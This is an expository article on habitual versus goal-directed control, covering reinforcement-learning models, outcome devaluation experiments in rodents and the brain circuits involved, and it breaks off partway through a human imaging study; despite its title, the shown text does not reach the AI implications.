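# Habitual and goal-directed control: how brains choose between habit and planning, and what this suggests about trained AI

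## Two ways of choosing an action

Habitual control and goal-directed control are two ways people and other animals choose what to do next. Psychologists have argued about the difference for about a century, and neuroscientists have since linked the two to partly separate brain circuits. Computer scientists draw a similar but not identical distinction between learning methods that plan ahead and methods that do not.

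A driver going home from work means to stop at a pharmacy off her usual route. If she has the errand in mind, she turns right at the second light, because that road goes to the pharmacy and she wants the medicine. But if she is thinking about a meeting, she may well turn left, as she does every other evening, and arrive home without the medicine. Drummond and Niv (2024) describe a similar slip, in which a person who has moved house takes the turn towards the old address.

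The right turn is a goal-directed action, which she chooses because of the outcome she expects and what that outcome is currently worth to her. The left turn is a habit, a learned response that a situation triggers regardless of its outcome's current value. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson defined the two this way in 1985, and *Motivational control of habits*, a recent brain-imaging study, quotes his description of habits as behaviour "simply triggered by the appropriate stimulus".

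*Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) sets two conditions for an action to count as goal-directed. The action must reflect knowledge of what it causes, and the person or animal must want that result when choosing. *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019) describes these conditions as a belief and a desire. Both are necessary. A driver who wants medicine but doesn't know which road leads to it can't choose to turn right in order to get it, and one who knows the road but has already bought the medicine no longer has that reason to turn. Experimenters can remove either condition by making the outcome undesirable or by breaking its link with the action, for instance by giving a rat food just as often when it doesn't press a lever. A rat that presses to get food should then press less.

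Drummond and Niv point out that a habit can be very sensitive to its surroundings (the habitual walker turns left at the correct corner) and that it usually formed because the action was repeatedly rewarded. But a habit is not sensitive to whether the action is still rewarding.

Researchers have a positive test for goal-directed action, but they have mostly identified habits by failure on that test. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019) object in *Hierarchical Action Control* that a person could also fail because she is confused or forgetful, or because she has trouble connecting what she believes about an outcome with what she wants. Her behaviour would look habitual even though the cause was faulty planning.

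The older debate was about whether animals plan at all. In the first half of the twentieth century, the dominant view was that animals learn stimulus-response associations, which link a situation to an action but contain no information about the outcome. Edward Tolman, who ran rats through mazes, thought they were learning something more like a map. The best evidence for his view was latent learning, in which rats that had explored a maze without reward later learned the way to food faster than rats new to the maze. Without reward, there should have been little to reinforce the correct turns, so the rats had apparently learned the layout. But experimenters have little control over what an animal sees in a maze, and navigation may rely on specialized mechanisms for geometry, so later researchers moved to a simpler task in which a rat presses a lever for food.

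### The distinction as arithmetic

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies how an agent (an animal, a person or a program) can learn from experience which actions bring the most reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) is the standard introductory textbook. A state is the situation the agent is in, and an action is something it can do there. A reward is the immediate payoff, written as a number. Value is the total reward the agent can expect in the long run. Choices should depend on value because many useful actions bring no immediate reward. Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and choosing well from then on.

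The lever task fits this scheme easily. Daw, Niv and Dayan drew it as a small tree in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, a 2005 paper that shaped much of the later work. A hungry rat starts in a box with a lever and a food magazine, a recess where pellets arrive. If the rat presses the lever, a pellet drops into the magazine. If it then enters the magazine, it eats, and the reward is 1. Any other order of actions earns 0. For example, a rat that goes to the magazine first finds it empty.

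One way to learn the values is to adjust them a little after every step:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here s is the state the agent was in, a is the action it took, r is the reward that followed at once, and s′ is the state in which it ended up. The symbol a′ ranges over the actions available in s′, and "max" picks out the highest value stored for any of them. If the trial is over, there is no next action and that term is 0. The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old value on the left. The bracket holds the prediction error: the reward that came, plus what the agent can now expect, minus what it had expected before. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error goes into the correction. (Many versions also shrink the next value by a discount factor, so that delayed rewards count for less. Two steps are too few for it to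 matter here.)

Model-free learning uses past rewards to estimate how good an action is, without predicting what the action leads to. It keeps only a cached value, a number for the action's long-run worth that does not record which outcomes produced it.

Model-based planning stores something else. The agent learns which states follow which actions, and how much each final state is worth, and it computes the value of an action when it has to choose:

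Q(s,a) = Σ T(s,a,s′) max Q(s′,a′)

T(s,a,s′) is the probability, according to the agent's learned model, that action a in state s leads to state s′. Σ adds up the results for every possible next state, each weighted by its probability. The formula defines each value by the values one step later, until it reaches the states that end the trial, where the value is the reward available there.

### One lever, one magazine, one pellet

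In this example, α is 0.5 and every cached value starts at 0. On the first trial, the rat presses the lever. There is no immediate reward, and the best value stored for the next state is still 0, so the error is 0 and the lever's value stays at 0. The rat then enters the magazine and eats. This time the error is 1, and the magazine's value rises by half of that, to 0.5.

On the second trial, the press leads to a state whose best action has a value of 0.5. The error is 0.5, and the lever's value rises to 0.25. Eating then produces an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the magazine's value rises to 0.75.

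| Rewarded trials | Cached value, lever | Cached value, magazine | Planner's value, lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 1 |

The last column assumes an idealised planner that expects every later trial to go as the first one did. (The planner that Daw and colleagues simulated instead began by treating all transitions as equally likely.) After a single trial, the idealised planner can combine the facts that the lever brings a pellet and that the magazine then brings a meal. The cached values lag because information about the reward moves back only one step per trial. In a chain of ten actions, the cached value of the first would stay at 0 until the tenth rewarded trial.

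Suppose that after the second trial the rat eats some pellets away from the lever, falls ill, and no longer wants them. In the planner's model, only the worth of the final state changes, from 1 to 0. The next time the planner evaluates the lever it gets 0, even though the rat hasn't pressed it again. The cached values are still 0.25 and 0.75. They aren't linked to pellets in particular, so what the rat learns about pellets elsewhere can't change them.

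The cached values can be corrected, but only if the rat takes the actions again, and the lever's value at first moves in the wrong direction. If the rat presses again and eats a pellet that is now worth 0, the magazine's value drops to 0.375, but the lever's value rises to 0.5 because it was updated while the magazine's stored value was still 0.75. The lever's value starts to fall only on the next trial. This relearning is one reason experimenters usually look for the difference in an extinction test, where the animal receives no outcomes and so can't learn anything new about what the action now earns.

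An outcome can also gain value. Dolan and Dayan describe an experiment in which thirsty rats that had no need for salt pressed a lever for either water or a sodium solution. When the experimenters later deprived the rats of salt, those that had worked for sodium pressed more than the others, even though the lever no longer delivered anything. A cached value that reflected only relief from thirst could not have produced that difference, so the rats must have learned what was in the solution.

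A cache is useful to a brain because planning takes more computation as the chain of steps gets longer. Two steps are easy to look through, but ten steps with three options at each make 59,049 paths, and a planner that takes shortcuts to get through them makes mistakes. Looking up a stored number takes the same small effort however long the chain is. Dolan and Dayan describe this as replacing computation with memory. The drawbacks are slow learning, as the table shows, and values that go out of date.

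### Two meanings of "habit"

A cached value doesn't change when the outcome becomes more or less valuable, and neither does a habit. Daw and colleagues equated the two on this basis, and much of the field followed. By the time Miller, Ludvig and colleagues wrote a later book chapter, *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, writers often used "model-free" and "habitual" interchangeably.

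Yet habits differ from model-free control, because the stimulus-response link that psychologists describe contains no estimate of value. According to *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* (Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood, 2021), a model-free learner chooses using a stored estimate of past reward that the situation calls up, whereas in a habit the situation calls up the response directly.

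In *Habits without Values*, Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig turned the older idea into a working model, in which a habit grows because the animal has recently taken the action. In a simplified version, the strength of the lever habit starts at 0. It moves halfway towards 1 each time the rat presses, and halfway towards 0 each time the rat does something else in the same situation. Unlike the update above, this calculation does not include reward, so after two presses the strength is 0.75 whether or not a pellet appeared. If an experimenter could get a rat to press a hundred times without reward, its cached value for the lever would stay at 0 while the habit reached nearly full strength.

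Reward still matters in such a model, but indirectly, because animals tend to repeat rewarded actions. The goal-directed system picks an action for its results, the animal performs it repeatedly, and the repetition makes it a habit. The chapter by Miller and colleagues includes a simulation of this process. For 1,000 trials, action A was rewarded half the time and action B never was, and then the odds switched. The goal-directed part of the model soon learned that B was better. The habit part favoured A for much longer, and switched to B only once the agent had been choosing B consistently.

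The devaluation test cannot distinguish the two accounts, since both predict that an animal will keep pressing for food it no longer wants. They differ over what builds this tendency. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* uses the example of a dog that gets a treat whenever it obeys. Model-free learning explains well why the dog obeys more often, even after the treats stop, but the explanation depends entirely on how much the treats were worth, and a habit in the classic sense is supposed to be independent of that. There is also biological evidence that repetition alone can produce learning. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) reports a dopamine signal in mice that strengthens repeated pairings of a sound with a movement, whatever the reward. Brains may well use both kinds of learning, so it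 is safer not to treat evidence that someone relies on cached values as evidence that she acts out of habit.

### When the two disagree

When a rat with long training has just learned to hate the pellets, its cached value for the lever is still 0.99, but its planner's value is 0. The rat must either press the lever or not. Arbitration is the process that determines whether habit or planning controls an action, or how much weight each gets.

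A rule that always followed the higher value estimate would have this rat pressing for food that makes it sick. Working out the full plan every time and checking it against the cache would give sensible answers, but it would save no computation, which is the reason for having a cache. Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain uses whichever estimate is less uncertain, and later theories have weighed the benefits of planning against the time and effort it takes. Balleine and Dezfouli doubt that a separate arbiter is needed. In their account, the two systems collaborate. The habit system retrieves a candidate action, and the goal-directed system then evaluates its outcome and allows or blocks the action.

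The driver at the second light faces the same conflict, because she is ready to turn left out of habit but has a reason to go right. What in her brain chooses between the two, and how can it choose before she has done the thinking that a habit is supposed to spare her?

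## Outcome devaluation experiments in rats and mice

A rat pressing a lever looks much the same whether habit or planning is producing the action. Since about 1980, the standard way to tell the two apart has been outcome devaluation, in which researchers make a reward unwanted after training and then test whether the action that earned it declines.

### The experiment, step by step

The experimenter first drops pellets into the food magazine without requiring a lever press, so that a hungry rat learns where food arrives. The rat then learns to press a lever for pellets. In early sessions every press usually earns one. Later, the experimenter may change the schedule, the rule that determines which presses earn food, so that fewer of them do.

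After training, the experimenter has to make the rat stop wanting the pellets. *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006), a doctoral thesis that reviews the classic experiments, describes how the psychologist C. D. Adams did this with lithium chloride, a salt that makes rats ill. Adams gave rats free pellets in the box and then injected them with the salt. Control rats spent time in the box without pellets and received harmless saline. Adams fed the rats in the box because rats that ate and fell ill somewhere else might have learned to avoid pellets only there.

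The illness has to follow pellets that the rat got for free. If the rat pressed the lever, ate and then felt sick, it might learn to avoid pressing. The experimenter therefore teaches the rat separately that the lever brings pellets and that pellets bring sickness, so that only a rat that combines the two has a reason to press less.

The other common method is satiety. Just before the test, the animal gets unlimited access to the food it has been working for. Because a full animal may press less for anything, the experimenter fills it up with a different food on another day and compares how much it presses on the two days. Each animal can serve as its own control because satiety wears off. Experimenters who use a taste aversion usually compare separate groups, because the aversion lasts.

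The rat then takes an extinction test, in which the lever is back but no food arrives. If pressing still delivered food, even a purely habitual rat would soon learn to slow down. Many experimenters then add a second test with the pellets restored to check that the devaluation worked, because a rat that kept pressing in the extinction test might still have liked pellets. If it presses less than the controls once pellets return, it had developed an aversion to them.

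### First failures, then overtraining

The early experiments found no sign of goal-directed action. Perez and Dickinson list three studies, published between 1974 and 1980, in which rats kept working for food they no longer wanted. In the last study, Adams gave rats one session in which every lever press earned a sucrose pellet. In the next four sessions, each half an hour long, a pellet became available after an unpredictable wait averaging 60 seconds, and the next press collected it. In the extinction test, when presses earned no pellets, rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed as much as the controls, as stimulus-response theory would predict. They pressed less once presses earned pellets again, which showed that the aversion had worked.

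In 1981 Adams and Dickinson got the opposite result. Their rats pressed a lever for one kind of pellet, either sugar or grain, and received the other kind whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then paired one of the two with illness until the rats refused to eat it. Rats that now refused the pellet they had worked for pressed less than rats that refused the other one. Both groups had been ill and had lost a familiar food, so the difference must have come from knowing which pellet the lever produced.

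The experiments of that year used short training. Nelson describes rats that earned 50 pellets at one press each and another 50 at an average of nine presses each. Adams therefore asked in 1982 whether longer training would remove the effect. He let some rats earn 100 pellets and others 500, always at one press each, then gave half of each group an aversion to the pellets. In the extinction test, rats with the aversion pressed significantly less than their controls after earning 100 pellets, but at about the same rate as their controls after earning 500. In the rewarded test that followed, rats with the aversion pressed less in both groups.

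This is the overtraining effect, the main reason psychologists believe that practice turns goal-directed actions into habits. But the rats with 500 pellets had also pressed five times as often, eaten five times as much in the box and spent longer in training. Adams ran further experiments to separate these factors. The table lists the groups that Nelson describes, with press counts calculated from the schedules.

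| Training | Presses (approx.) | Pellets earned | Less pressing after devaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One press per pellet, short | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| One press per pellet, long | 500 | 500 | No |
| Mostly nine presses per pellet, over 2 days | 500 | 100 | Yes |
| Mostly nine presses per pellet, over 10 days | 500 | 100 | No |
| Mostly ten presses per pellet, short | 550 | 100 | Yes |
| Mostly ten presses per pellet, long | 4,550 | 500 | No |
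| Nine sessions of free pellets, then ten presses per pellet | 550 | 100 | No |

Repetition alone can't explain these results. Rats that made about 500 presses in two days stayed sensitive to devaluation, while rats that made the same number over ten days did not. The rats in the last row pressed no more than the short-training group above them, but they had eaten many free pellets while the levers were out of reach, and they ignored the devaluation. Something about long experience with the food made a difference. If a habit strengthened a little with each press, as in the model Miller and colleagues proposed, the two groups should have behaved alike.

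### Why the schedule matters

The experiments that failed before 1981 all used interval schedules, in which time has to pass before another reward becomes available. Perez and Dickinson compare this with a flower that refills with nectar after a visit. Adams and Dickinson succeeded with a ratio schedule, in which each press has the same chance of earning food no matter how long ago the last pellet came.

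Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams compared ratio and interval schedules directly in 1983. After some initial practice, rats had two sessions on one of the schedules and earned 30 pellets in each session. The schedules usually also differ in how likely a press is to earn a pellet, so the experimenters gave some ratio rats the same probability of reward per press as the interval rats they were paired with. In another pair of groups, they matched the time between rewards. In both comparisons, devaluation reduced pressing in the ratio rats but had no detectable effect on the interval rats. Several laboratories have since replicated the difference.

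The 1983 experiment held constant the probability that an action led to reward, and the rats still differed. Perez and Dickinson point out that this difference is hard to explain with the usual formulas of reinforcement learning, in which the value of an action depends on that probability.

Dickinson proposed in 1985 that goal-directed control depends on something else, the correlation an animal experiences between how fast it responds and how often rewards come. On a ratio schedule the relation is a straight line:

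Y = nB

B is the number of presses per minute, Y is the number of rewards per minute, and n is the probability that a press pays. On an interval schedule the curve flattens out. Researchers still disagree about its exact shape, but a widely used version is

Y = B / (tB + a)

where t is the average interval and a is a constant that depends on the conditions of the experiment. Suppose that one press in ten pays on the ratio schedule, and that the interval schedule has an average wait of half a minute and a equal to 1.

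| Presses per minute | Rewards per minute, ratio | Rewards per minute, interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 20 | 2 | 1.82 |
| 40 | 4 | 1.90 |

If a rat on a ratio schedule doubles its presses from 20 to 40, it gets twice as much food, while a rat on an interval schedule gets only about 5% more, which it would hardly notice. The rat on the interval schedule therefore has little evidence that its pressing makes any difference, even though every pellet it eats followed a press.

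Dickinson used the same idea to explain overtraining. A new rat presses the lever irregularly, so it gets plenty of food in the minutes when it presses often and none in the minutes when it doesn't press. After long practice, it presses at a steady rate. The lever still works the same way, but the rat no longer varies its behaviour enough to see the connection between pressing and food.

Perez and Dickinson built a computer model on this proposal. In the model, the animal remembers the last 400 seconds as 20 samples of 20 seconds each, counts the presses and rewards in each sample, and calculates the correlation between the two counts. This also explains why food should follow the press closely. A pellet that arrives 32 seconds late always falls in a later sample than the press that earned it, which weakens the correlation. Urcelay and Jonkman found in 2019 that a delay of 20 seconds was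 enough to abolish rats' sensitivity to devaluation. The correlation can't fully explain the pressing, though, because rats on interval schedules press steadily despite experiencing very little correlation. Perez and Dickinson therefore add a separate habit system, which learns from rewards that come right after a response.

### Two actions for two foods

The overtraining effect also depends on how many different responses the animal can make. In 1985, Colwill and Rescorla trained rats to make two responses for the same reward, one practised moderately and the other extensively. The rats also learned to poke their noses into a hole for a second reward. When the experimenters paired one of the rewards with illness, the extensively practised response was just as sensitive to the devaluation as the moderately practised one. In a 1988 experiment, the same researchers found that extra training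 made rats more sensitive to devaluation.

In a 2010 experiment by Kosaki and Dickinson, one group of rats could choose between two levers, one for grain pellets and the other for sugar solution, both on interval schedules. The other group had a single lever on the same kind of schedule and received the second food at a matching rate without having to press for it. After one food was devalued, the rats trained with a choice pressed less for it, even when only one lever was present in the test, whereas the rats trained with one lever did not.

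The correlation account explains this result better than the idea that learning to pause interferes with goal-directed control. A rat that moves between two levers has periods when it doesn't press for sugar and gets none, so it keeps seeing that each food depends on what it does. Interval schedules do encourage pausing, because the longer a rat waits, the more likely its next press is to produce food. But both groups had the same reason to pause, and only one became insensitive to devaluation.

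Most laboratory studies of habit use one lever and one food, while animals outside the laboratory nearly always have other things to do. Habits may therefore be easier to produce in a test box than elsewhere.

### Breaking the link between action and outcome

Devaluation makes the animal want the food less. In the second test, contingency degradation, the food stays as attractive as before but is just as likely to arrive without the action.

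In an experiment that Balleine and Dickinson reported in 1998, each press had a 5% chance of earning food. The experimenters then added a 5% chance of free food in every second without a press. A rat would now get three rewards a minute on average whether it pressed once a second or not at all.

Free food also keeps a rat busy eating, which could by itself reduce its pressing. To control for this, Balleine and Dickinson gave some rats free food of the kind they were working for and gave others a different kind. Both groups had extra food to eat, but the second group, which could still get more of a particular food by pressing, pressed more.

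An omission schedule makes the action counterproductive. In 1998 Dickinson, Squire and colleagues trained rats on two levers that both earned pellets. Some rats earned 120 pellets on each lever, others 360. The experimenters then delivered sugar solution at random times, about every 30 seconds, but pressing one of the levers delayed it. Rats with the shorter training learned to press that lever less. Rats with the longer training pressed both levers equally and so kept delaying the sugar. Overtraining thus made rats less sensitive to the effects of their actions, as well as to the value of the outcome. The rats had two levers, but both had earned the same pellets, which suggests that a second action may not protect against habit unless it earns something different.

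### Exceptions to the overtraining effect

Long practice quite often fails to produce insensitivity to devaluation. Smeets, Minnaard and colleagues (2022), in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, trained 47 rats to press for alcohol on a ratio schedule that required three presses on average. They devalued the alcohol by letting the rats drink it for 45 minutes before the test, and used a weak sugar solution as the comparison. Because intoxication alone might reduce pressing, they also ran a version with weaker alcohol. The rats were still sensitive to devaluation after at least 100 sessions, far more training than Adams gave.

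Ordinary mice have behaved similarly. In *The human VGLUT3-pT8I mutation elicits uneven striatal DA signaling*, mice without the mutation spent 16 days earning a sucrose pellet with every nose poke. They made 42.8 pokes on average when they wanted the pellets and 21.0 after devaluation. Ratio schedules might explain both results, but interval schedules don't always make animals insensitive to devaluation. The unmodified mice in *Male DAT Val559 Mice Exhibit Compulsive Behavior under Devalued Reward Conditions* remained sensitive on both kinds of schedule, although less so on the interval schedule. Mice in earlier experiments had become insensitive, but they had a different genetic background. Hunger seems to matter too. Hadjas, Lüscher and Simmler (2019), in *Aberrant habit formation in the Sapap3-knockout mouse model of obsessive-compulsive disorder*, found that mice on restricted food tended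 to stay goal-directed, while mice that could eat freely at home were more likely to form habits.

At the other extreme, Neuroscience News reported in 2026 that researchers at Kyoto University had produced habits in mice within four days with a two-stage training programme. Results this far apart show that actions don't become habits after a fixed number of sessions or rewards.

Predictability may be a better guide to when habits form. In Nelson's experiments, rats became insensitive to devaluation around the time their pressing settled to a stable rate. When Nelson then changed the schedule or the size of the reward, extensively trained rats appeared sensitive again. They also stayed sensitive if the relation between pressing and reward had never been consistent. Nelson suggests that habits form once the animal can predict how its behaviour and rewards go together. This differs slightly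 from Dickinson's view that a well-practised animal stops experiencing the relation at all. Either view would explain why changing the schedule or reward size brings back goal-directed control.

Thrailkill and colleagues (2018), in *Stimulus Control of Actions and Habits*, also link habit to attention and to how predictable the reward is. They point out that particular stimuli usually trigger habits in everyday life, but in most lever experiments there is no such signal and the rat can press whenever it likes.

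### Recent experiments with mice

Neuroscientists who want to watch the same brain cells while a habit forms must hold the animal's head still under a microscope. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) showed that the classic effects still occur under this restraint. Their 27 mice pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. After the same early training, one group had two daily sessions on an interval schedule with an average wait of 30 seconds, and the other had seven.

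Before one test, each mouse drank its fill of the flavour it had worked for, and before another it drank the other flavour. Mice with two training sessions pressed much less after drinking the flavour they had worked for, but mice with seven showed no reliable difference between the tests. The researchers then delivered the drink every 20 seconds, but each press restarted the 20-second wait. The mice with more training pressed more and so earned less. The next day, in a test without rewards, they again pressed more than the others.

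In an experiment like this, mice are goal-directed after two days and habitual after seven, but the results can't show what happened in between. If ten mice each switched to habit in a single trial, one mouse per day, the group average would shift by a tenth each day and look like gradual learning, even though no mouse learned gradually.

Kishore Kuchibhotla's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University found a way to follow each animal continuously. In *Revealing abrupt transitions from goal-directed to habitual behavior* (*Nature Communications*, March 2026), Moore, Wang and colleagues trained mice to respond to one sound and not another, with plain water as the reward for a correct response. Most such experiments keep the animals thirsty, and a very thirsty mouse responds nearly every time whether it is planning or not. These mice could freely drink slightly acidic water in their home cages,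 so they worked for plain water only because it tasted better. They learned to tell the sounds apart as quickly as thirsty mice did.

At first the mice alternated between periods of responding to the rewarded sound and periods of ignoring it, apparently depending on whether they wanted a drink. After thousands of trials, they abruptly began responding every time, although the researchers had changed nothing. After the switch, the mice no longer adjusted to devaluation, which supports the idea that they were now acting from habit. Some later returned to goal-directed behaviour, according to Johns Hopkins University's press release *Habits form far faster than science previously thought, new research shows*.

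That headline is a little misleading, because the mice needed thousands of trials before the switch, though the switch itself was sudden. Kuchibhotla infers from this that something in the brain must control it. That may be right, but a gradual process could also produce a sudden change. If a habit slowly grows stronger and the mouse follows whichever influence is stronger, its behaviour could change in a single trial once the habit becomes the stronger one, without any separate controller.

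### Reading a negative result

An animal that presses less in the extinction test must have remembered what pressing the lever produced and taken into account that it no longer wanted that outcome. This is good evidence of goal-directed control. Continued pressing is much harder to interpret. Balleine and Dezfouli point out that researchers who call it a habit are treating the lack of a difference between two groups as a finding, and a small or noisy experiment can easily miss a real difference.

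Even when animals are truly insensitive to devaluation, the cause may be faulty planning rather than a strong habit, and the rewarded test can't distinguish the two. It shows that the rat dislikes the pellet once the pellet is in its mouth, but not that the rat could think of the pellet while standing at the lever. Interfering with the brain can provide better evidence. When Manusky and colleagues suppressed activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, their extensively trained mice became sensitive to devaluation again, so the mice must still have known what the lever earned.

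## Brain circuits studied by lesion, inactivation and recording

The dorsolateral striatum, which Manusky and colleagues silenced in their mice, is the upper outer part of the striatum, a large structure deep in each half of the brain. The striatum receives signals from most of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and sends signals through several smaller structures to the thalamus, a relay near the middle of the brain. The thalamus connects back to the cortex, completing a loop. Different areas of cortex have partly separate loops through different parts of the striatum.

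The dorsomedial (upper inner) striatum is part of a loop with the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. The dorsolateral striatum is part of a loop with areas that handle sensation and movement. In people, a band of nerve fibres divides the striatum into the caudate and the putamen. *Maturation of striatal dopamine supports the development of habitual behavior through adolescence* (Petrie, Parr and colleagues, 2025) matches the caudate to the rodent dorsomedial striatum and the putamen to the dorsolateral striatum. The posterior (rear) putamen matches the dorsolateral striatum most closely, because sensory and motor areas of cortex connect there, while prefrontal areas connect further forward.

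### Damage to the striatum

The oldest way to find out what a brain region does is to damage it and see what the animal can no longer do. Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004), in *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, compared rats with lesions (areas of damage) in the dorsolateral striatum to rats given a sham operation. Both groups learned to press a lever for sucrose on interval schedules, which tend to produce habits. The researchers then gave some rats in each group an aversion to sucrose, and these rats drank less of it whether or not they had a lesion. Among those with the aversion, the sham-operated rats kept pressing the lever in the extinction test, while the rats with lesions pressed less.

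A second experiment added rats with lesions in the dorsomedial striatum, and these rats did not press significantly less after devaluation. Brain damage in general therefore doesn't make rats goal-directed. But this experiment couldn't show what the dorsomedial striatum normally does, because the schedule had made even the sham-operated rats insensitive to devaluation. Detecting a loss of goal-directed control requires training that leaves intact rats sensitive to devaluation. With such training, lesions of the dorsomedial striatum make habitual behaviour appear early, according to Dolan and Dayan. Balleine and Dezfouli add that these lesions also make rats less sensitive to contingency degradation.

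This pattern is a double dissociation, meaning that damage to one region removes habit and spares goal-directed control, while damage to the other does the reverse. It is stronger evidence for separate circuits than a single lesion result would be. If only the dorsomedial lesion had an effect, one circuit might still produce both kinds of control, with goal-directed control being more easily disrupted. That wouldn't explain why a lesion elsewhere removes habit and leaves goal-directed control intact.

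Lesions can show that a behaviour depends on a region without showing what the region contributes. Habits are usually fast, and Balleine and Dezfouli point out that a rat without a working dorsolateral striatum may have more time to plan before it acts. In that case the region need not suppress planning, because the habit would normally produce an action before planning finished. They also caution that dorsomedial lesions could leave a rat with faulty planning instead of a stronger habit.

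### Two neighbouring areas of prefrontal cortex

The prelimbic cortex and the infralimbic cortex lie one above the other in the middle of the rat's prefrontal cortex. Dolan and Dayan review a lesion experiment that separated the two regions' roles. The experimenters damaged the prelimbic cortex in one group of rats and the infralimbic cortex in another, and gave a third group sham operations. After they excluded rats with misplaced lesions, the groups had 10, 7 and 10 animals, respectively.

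Each rat learned to press a lever in one chamber, earning about 500 rewards, and another lever in a different-looking chamber, earning only 50. One lever earned pellets and the other earned sugar solution. Before each test, the rat had an hour of free access to one of the two foods, and then spent 15 minutes in each chamber with no rewards.

| Group | Less pressing after devaluation, 50 rewards? | Less pressing after devaluation, about 500 rewards? |
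|---|---|---|
| Sham operation | Yes | No |
| Prelimbic lesion | No | No |
| Infralimbic lesion | Yes | Yes |

The lesions changed only whether the food's value affected the rats' pressing, not how fast the rats learned to press or how firmly they refused the food they had just eaten.

The same sham-operated rats were goal-directed in one chamber and habitual in the other on the same day. A single setting for the whole animal couldn't produce this result, so arbitration, however it works, must settle control separately for particular actions or situations.

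The prelimbic cortex seems to matter mainly while the animal is learning. Dolan and Dayan note that prelimbic lesions disrupt goal-directed action if made before training, but not if made afterwards. Tran-Tu-Yen, Marchand and colleagues (2009) switched the region off temporarily and also described its role as transient, in *Transient role of the rat prelimbic cortex in goal-directed behaviour*. Some other part of the brain must be able to use the knowledge once the rat has it.

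### Overtrained rats that become goal-directed again

The infralimbic lesions were made before training, so the rats may never have formed a habit, or they may have formed one that did not control their behavior. Temporarily inactivating the region after training can distinguish these possibilities. Coutureau and Killcross (2003), in *Inactivation of the infralimbic prefrontal cortex reinstates goal-directed responding in overtrained rats*, found that rats whose pressing had become habitual were goal-directed again while the region was inactivated.

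This result matters most for arbitration of all those in this section. Like the mice that Manusky and colleagues studied, these rats must have kept their knowledge of what the lever earned throughout overtraining, and something that depends on the infralimbic cortex must have stopped them from using it. If long practice had erased that knowledge, only habit would remain and there would be nothing to arbitrate. The result also limits Dickinson's explanation of overtraining, because even if a well-practised rat stops experiencing the connection between pressing and food, it doesn't have to forget it.

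Experiments without surgery support the same conclusion. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes work by Steinfeld and Bouton in which rats had a little lever training in one chamber and then much more in a second. After devaluation, they pressed habitually in the second chamber but were goal-directed in the first. In another experiment, rats with the same training were also goal-directed in a third chamber. The habit was largely limited to the chamber where it had formed, while knowledge of what the lever earned carried over to new places.

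The evidence doesn't clearly show that the infralimbic cortex arbitrates between habit and planning, or even that it switches planning off. Dolan and Dayan know of no direct connection from it to the dorsolateral striatum, so any influence on habits there would have to be indirect. They also note that researchers don't agree on which area of the primate brain corresponds to the infralimbic cortex.

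The infralimbic cortex apparently helps to build habits, in addition to its role at the moment of choice. Smith and Graybiel used optogenetics, a method that makes chosen brain cells respond to light, to disturb the region while rats overtrained in a T-shaped maze. *Investigating habits* reports that they left the region alone during the later test, yet the rats avoided the devalued goal as if they had never had the extra training. If the infralimbic cortex only blocked planning at the moment of choice, these rats should have behaved habitually once it was working again.

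*Optogenetic dissection of medial prefrontal cortex circuitry* summarises experiments in which silencing the region after a habit had formed made rats drop that habit and develop a new one. Silencing it again during the new habit brought back the old one, which wouldn't happen if the region only switched behaviour between habit and planning.

In *Habitual Behavior Is Mediated by a Shift in Response-Outcome Encoding*, Barker, Glen and colleagues (2018) recorded from infralimbic cells in mice and found that their activity carried information about the outcome of a press during goal-directed behaviour but not during habits. Because a recorded signal could be a by-product of the change in behaviour, they also silenced the region at the moment of each press. Habitual mice then became sensitive again to a change in what pressing produced, which is much better evidence than the recording alone that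 infralimbic activity at that moment helps to maintain the habit.

*The Role Of Infralimbic Cortex In Switching Between An Instrumental Behavior's Status*, a University of Vermont thesis by Broomer, reports the result that is hardest to reconcile with the infralimbic cortex being simply a habit region. Broomer trained rats so that the same response was goal-directed in one place and habitual in another. Inactivating the infralimbic cortex turned the goal-directed action into a habit, the opposite of what Coutureau and Killcross had found. In rats with only a little training in one place, inactivation had no effect. Broomer suggests that when an animal has learned conflicting things, the region helps it switch to goal-directed or habitual control, whichever the situation calls for.

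This proposal comes closer to arbitration, but inactivation alone can't confirm it. Inactivating the infralimbic cortex would change behaviour in the same way whether it compared habit with planning, supplied information for a comparison made elsewhere, or only passed on the result. To identify an arbiter, researchers would need to find a signal that reflects the relative merits of the two systems before the choice, then show that changing the signal shifts control without damaging either system. Some imaging studies have looked for such signals in people, but Balleine and Dezfouli still consider it unknown whether an arbiter exists.

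### The posterior putamen in people

Human studies rely mostly on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. Dolan and Dayan describe an experiment by Tricomi and colleagues in which people became insensitive to devaluation after long training. As training went on, the cues for their actions produced more activity around the right posterior putamen, much as the rat experiments would suggest.

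In *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*, Johri, Kluen and colleagues (2026) asked whether brain activity during training could predict who would later act from habit. Their 199 participants, 55 of them psychiatric patients, swiped left or right on a trackball to collect gold or silver coins. The researchers then told them that the piggy bank for one kind of coin was full. When offered coins directly, the participants preferred the kind that still counted, so they had understood the change. In the final test, they swiped for 90 seconds without seeing what they earned.

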